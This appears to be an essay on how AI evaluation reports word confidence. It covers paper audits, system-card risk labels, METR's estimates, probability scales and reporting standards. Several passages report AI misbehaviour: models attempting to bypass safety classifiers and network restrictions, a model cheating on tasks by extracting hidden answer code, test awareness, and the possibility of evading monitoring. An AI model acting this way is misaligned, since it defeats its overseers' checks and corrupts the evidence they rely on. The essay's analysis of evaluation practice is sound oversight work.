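An overall figure of 70% would not mean a 30% chance of disaster, because a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. Thorough developers also get lower totals, since every extra claim they state openly reduces the figure. The results show that a developer can be fairly sure of every step and still have weak grounds for stating the conclusion without qualification. They don't show that any real safety case is overconfident, because Barrett and colleagues used invented probabilities to illustrate the method.

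### Audits of papers and model reports

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of particular models. A reader might come away believing that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" when the researchers had tested one small model without web search or other tools.

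The models were also usually behind the best ones available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Few papers included test dates, so the researchers estimated most of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Teams that report test dates may also be more careful in other ways, so the true gap for the remaining papers is uncertain.

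This is good evidence that many abstracts make broader claims than the tests justify, although some of the papers may have tested enough models to support a general claim. It doesn't show that the conclusions are false, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. They also say they are not accusing individual researchers of bad faith. The direction of the error still matters for oversight, because an overseer who reads that AI cannot do something dangerous may be relying on a test of a model that developers have long since surpassed.

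Audits of developers' reports have mostly found gaps in disclosure. In a preliminary review of nine documents published from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another.

Even the one complete result, from the model card for Claude 2, leaves out the rate that matters to users, which is the share of responses that are harmful. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were more harmful than a refusal. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five such responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

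Developers may be disclosing less about their models. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a measure of this disclosure, fell from 58 to 40. A developer that discloses less is not necessarily exaggerating, but outsiders have fewer ways to check.

### What "very low" risk means

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) rates alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview." Alignment risk here means the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models will substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes. The section explaining the rating gives no probability and refers readers to earlier documents for much of the argument.

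Without a number, "very low" can cover quite different levels of risk. In its earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated a closely related risk, sabotage risk, as "very low but not negligible." By Anthropic's own account, the risk is higher for the later Mythos Preview, but the label is still "very low," so readers cannot tell whether the risk rose by 10% or became ten times as high.

The difference between neighboring labels is just as unclear. When Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, the summary described alignment risk as "low," while the detailed section described it as "very low." Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later. The mistake made the risk sound higher than Anthropic believed it was, so it was not an overclaim, but someone who read only the summary had no figure to check the label against.

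Anthropic supports the July rating mainly by comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall, shows no more worrying tendencies, and is no better at acting covertly in ways that would reduce confidence in the assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had likewise argued in May that the model was no advance on the company's most capable one. Such comparisons save a lot of repeated work, but a mistake in the first assessment carries over to every later one.

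Anthropic also has direct evidence from monitoring Opus 5 in internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. It found no sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and no overtly malicious action. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably the monitoring catches such behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, but thinks this is unlikely to have changed the overall conclusions.

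### A firmer conclusion about biological weapons

The wording on biological and chemical weapons comes closer to an overclaim. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." In July, it concluded the same about Opus 5, but the summary of the Opus 5 system card contains no such caveat.

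The tests don't clearly show that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, which would have justified the firmer wording. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is less capable depends partly on three runs of an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other.

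If the choice of model made no difference and exactly one of the three runs was going to succeed, the Mythos run would have a one in three chance of being the successful one. The count alone is therefore very weak evidence. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 failed by getting stuck in long checks of its own work, a problem the company says it had seen in other tasks. That is more informative than the count, although Anthropic admits that it has not run the experiments at scale.

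In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi rejects the reasoning. He argues that a competent user would not let a model sit idle for eight hours of a $10,000 experiment, and that what matters is how much such a user could get out of the model. Anthropic holds that even expert researchers find it difficult to get the best scientific work out of these models. Both could be right about different users, but a threshold for catastrophic weapons has to allow for the most skilled ones.

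Anthropic published the details this criticism relies on, including the number of runs, and the conclusion may be correct. But an overseer who read only the July summary would not learn that the judgment about the comparison model had been close.

### Three estimates for one model

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced a similar choice of wording when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, meaning how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

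| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Under its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, it could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate.

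METR still reached a conclusion about risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR states this basis openly and words the conclusion as a belief, so the post does not overclaim. But a reader who trusts METR as an independent tester could easily assume that the conclusion came from METR's own measurements, and would then be overconfident because of that trust rather than the post's wording.

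METR makes a weaker inference when it treats the discovery of so much obvious misbehavior as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. The discovery shows that OpenAI looks for problems and shares what it finds, but monitoring could catch every clumsy attempt to cheat and still miss a model that hid its intentions well. METR recognizes this and warns that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

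Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This claim is stronger than METR's, which concerned the more extreme "Critical" threshold, and the card's introduction states it without qualification. It may be justified, because OpenAI had far more evidence about its own models than METR did. The introduction also states that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of misuse, but test results alone can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

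### Who controls the evidence

Developers benefit from favorable conclusions, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR also considers such reviews reasonable, since developers would otherwise share fewer technical details.

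OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. There is no evidence that OpenAI used this power. But if a developer can block unfavorable reports, the published reports may be more favorable overall than the full set, even if each one is accurate.

Developers also run most of the tests themselves and decide which results to release. Anthropic concludes that AI has not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, but publishes only some of the measures behind this conclusion, citing competition. The company may well be right, and its reason for secrecy is plausible. It also volunteers that Opus 5 now does so well on an older set of research tasks that the results can no longer show the model is below the threshold.

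A developer's incentive to exaggerate does not prove that it has exaggerated. To check whether its conclusions go too far, an outsider would need the unpublished results as well as the published ones. METR similarly says that checking whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

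## How should an evaluation report express confidence?

An evaluation report should state how likely its main conclusion is to be true, preferably as a number, and say separately how strong the evidence is. It should also limit the conclusion to the system and conditions the evaluators tested. AI reporting standards mainly make evaluators disclose more about their tests, and few deal with how firmly evaluators word their conclusions.

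### What readers take probability words to mean

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack in mind, but a senior policy official took the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed fixed probability ranges for a few terms.

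Other organizations have since set their own ranges, including the US intelligence community, in its analysis standard ICD 203, and the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research.

| Term | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | No term | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
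| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No term | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

A 15% risk is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but only "unlikely" under the IPCC scale, so an evaluator who uses these terms has to name the scale. Neither scale suits catastrophic risks, because ICD 203 has no term for a risk of one in 10,000 and the IPCC's lowest term covers both one in 200 and one in a million.

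Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from IPCC reports, and many put "very likely" well below 90%, even when they could consult the IPCC's table. In a later study in 24 countries, Budescu and other colleagues (2014) found that readers' estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Estimates came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)." The participants were members of the public, so professionals who use a scale every day may do better.

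Because readers take these words to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended, they tend to overestimate the risk, whether a report says that harm is "very unlikely" or that a model is "very likely" to be safe. Flat statements such as "the model is safe" mislead in the opposite direction, by making the risk look smaller than it is. Adding a number to a probability word can make a report both sound more confident and be more accurate.

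### Likelihood and strength of evidence

"We have moderate confidence that the model meets the standard" could mean the chance is about 60%, or it could mean the evidence is moderately good. To prevent this confusion, ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC also treats the two separately. It bases confidence on the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement, and uses the likelihood scale for probabilities.

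Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence should change them. If thousands of flips have shown that a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the next flip is 50%. If nobody knows anything about the coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely, the chance is also 50%. Three heads in a row should leave the first estimate almost unchanged but raise the second to 80%.

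Suppose evaluators estimate that two AI models each have an 80% chance of meeting a release standard, after testing the first for months and the second for two days. An overseer who has to decide today should treat the models alike if errors would be equally harmful. But if she can wait, another week of testing is more likely to change her mind about the second model. She can use the probability to decide whether to release a model and the strength of the evidence to decide whether to test it further.

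### False precision

A number can also make evaluators seem to know more than they do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with sample passages for developers to follow. One passage gives a fictional model's average score as 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs of the whole test.

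Repeated runs of the same test show how much the score varies from one run to the next. They do not show how it would change with different questions. If a test had 48 questions, each marked right or wrong, the choice of questions alone would add an uncertainty of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.473 \times 0.527}{48}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 points in either direction. In another of the sample passages, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The published interval lies entirely below 60%, but an interval of 33% to 61% would not.

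Even a correctly calculated interval covers only some of the uncertainty. METR first calculated an interval for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting its cheating attempts as failures. When METR discarded those attempts instead, its estimate fell well outside that interval.

Evaluators can reduce false precision by rounding, giving an interval and saying which sources of error the interval leaves out. Replacing the number with a word removes too much information. ICD 203 allows "very likely safe" for both an 81% and a 94% chance of safety, although the risk is about three times as high in the first case.

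### What the AI reporting standards require

Several of STREAM's 28 criteria cover conclusions. Developers have to connect each conclusion to specific evidence, say what results would have changed it, and disclose whether they registered that interpretation in advance. They also have to describe any notable disagreements and say how long their staff had to consider the results before release. In one sample passage, a company sends two government institutes a list of five warning signs before testing begins, and any three of the signs would raise the model's risk rating.

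These criteria mainly address completeness. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations or risk judgments are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. A report could therefore get full marks and still overclaim. The requirement to name contrary evidence may indirectly discourage overconfident wording, because it is awkward to call a conclusion certain and then list results that would overturn it.

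In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short form that lists a model's test scores with the metric and prompting method behind each. They filled it in for three models from public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 scores but could not establish the metric for any of them. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single safety score of 80.6, an average over six sets of tests that could hide a poor result on one of them. The form shows where reporting is incomplete, but the filled-in versions have no column for confidence intervals or space for an overall conclusion.

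The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* is a website that assembles such information automatically. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) applied it to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

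This system adds wording beside the score but leaves the developer's own conclusion unchanged. In the view for non-specialists, a missing setting appears as a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A policymaker who would not recognize a missing technical field may understand that warning.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a standard for wording conclusions. It proposes four assurance levels, which indicate how much an auditor could examine and therefore how far readers can rely on the findings.

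| Level | Typical basis | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of testing, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skilled prompting to reveal, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months of testing, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years of access to all models and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
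| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to detect deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit report would have to state its level, its scope, anything the auditors excluded and any reservations they had. In the sample conclusion for the first level, the auditors state the three-week limit and the type of access, then say they found no evidence of a particular ability. This is more careful than saying the model lacks the ability, which an audit at this level could not establish. Auditors would also withdraw findings that no longer applied because the system had changed too much.

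The assurance level describes the strength of the evidence, so the report still has to state the likelihood. A reader could mistake a high level for a low risk, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could be highly assured that a company's safeguards are very poor. One of their sample conclusions is that the risk from a company's models is "currently low," but they give no number for "low." The third and fourth assurance levels are not yet feasible.

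There is little evidence that any of these proposals improves decisions. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports with a draft of STREAM, but this tested only how consistent the scoring was. Dhar and colleagues write that their form has yet to be shown useful. Reuel and colleagues received mostly positive comments in interviews and plan more systematic tests with users. Their figures describe how developers report results now, not whether the cards change what developers or readers do.

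### Does admitting uncertainty cost credibility?

An evaluator who expresses uncertainty may worry that readers will instead trust a rival who sounds certain. The experiments on financial advisers partly support this worry, but later work suggests that the loss of trust depends on how she expresses the uncertainty.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration, some with a numerical range and others with a statement that they were uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

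In the 11 studies (4,806 participants) reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), people rated advisers less favorably for saying they were "not sure," but not for giving a probability or a range, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, people were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. An evaluator can therefore write "There is an 80% chance that the model meets the standard" without apologizing for the uncertainty.

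These results do not remove the worry entirely. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and most students still preferred the one with the more extreme figures. Readers could likewise prefer an evaluator who writes 95% to one who writes 80% on the same evidence. The studies also used ordinary facts and forecasts, and the readers had no stake in a product launch. A developer that wants to release a model may prefer a report without qualifications even if it trusts the qualified one more.

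### Risk reports and decisions

In the closest experiment on AI documentation, *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) measured how sure people were of a decision before and after they read about risks. The paper introduces a system that drafts a risk report for an AI model from the documentation of similar models and records of real incidents, and tests it with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals.

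Each participant chose between two models for a media task, such as transcribing speech for subtitles, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then read a risk report on the models and a description of a real incident, such as a speech system that had invented violent language during pauses. They could change their choice before rating their confidence again. Everyone did this twice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with the risk sections of the models' original documentation.

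Developers and media professionals were significantly less confident after reading, but designers were not. Rao and colleagues attribute part of the fall in confidence to RiskRAG's concrete examples of harm. Their statistics do not support this, because the fall was not significantly larger with RiskRAG than with the original documentation in any of the three groups. The incident that everyone read about could have caused it.

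The study also can't show whether the lower confidence was an improvement, because Rao and colleagues deliberately used models of similar quality, so neither choice was wrong. They found that developers and designers explained their choices better after reading RiskRAG reports. Between 58% and 70% of each group preferred those reports to the original documentation, so detailed information about risks did not deter most readers.

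Standard warnings are probably less useful, because a warning that appears unchanged on thousands of models cannot help a reader choose between them. Rao and colleagues found that only 14% of 450,000 published model descriptions mentioned risks, and that 96% of those repeated text from other descriptions.

No known experiment has varied the wording of an AI evaluation report and recorded whether readers would release the model. The 24-model experiment proposed earlier would test this directly. For now, the evidence for better wording comes from studies of other kinds of text.

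### Rewriting an overconfident conclusion

Suppose an evaluator has tested whether a model can write working exploits, and the developer will not release it if it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts. Her draft conclusion reads:

> Extensive testing confirms that the model cannot write working exploits. It is safe to release.

A calibrated version might read:

> The model probably meets the developer's 10% limit (about an 80% chance), but the evidence is weak. We tested version 2.1 on 60 tasks with its safety filters off, allowing one attempt at each. It succeeded on two (3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 12%). We spent only two days looking for better prompts. We would withdraw our conclusion if the model succeeded on 20 or more of 200 new tasks. One of our four testers disagrees with the conclusion because she expects attackers to do much better with repeated attempts. We did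 not assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The revised version replaces "extensive testing" with 60 tasks and one attempt at each, and it limits the conclusion to one version of the model. It drops "cannot" because the model succeeded twice. It also drops "safe to release" because that depends on how much risk the overseer is willing to accept, which the test did not measure.

The interval shows that the true success rate could be above the limit. The 80% figure also includes the evaluator's judgment. If she had considered every success rate equally likely beforehand, two successes in 60 independent attempts would give a 95% chance that the rate is below 10%. She lowered this to 80% because the tasks may not be typical and better prompts might have produced more successes. A reader who thinks that reduction is too small can say so, which would be difficult if she had written only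 "probably."

The strength of the evidence is stated in its own sentence near the beginning because some overseers will read no further. Mentioning the two days' work on prompts explains why the evidence is weak and suggests what to do about it.

The condition for withdrawing the conclusion is specific enough to test. A model with a true success rate of 5% would meet it less than 1% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% would meet it about 98% of the time. The evaluator should register the condition with an outside body before running the new test, so she can't relax it after seeing the result.

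The report gives the dissenting tester's reason because a vote count would not help the overseer judge whether the tester is right. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts at a task would succeed 26% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that lacks the skill for a task will keep failing at it, which makes the attempts unlikely to be independent. The overseer can measure the true figure by ordering a test with ten attempts per task.
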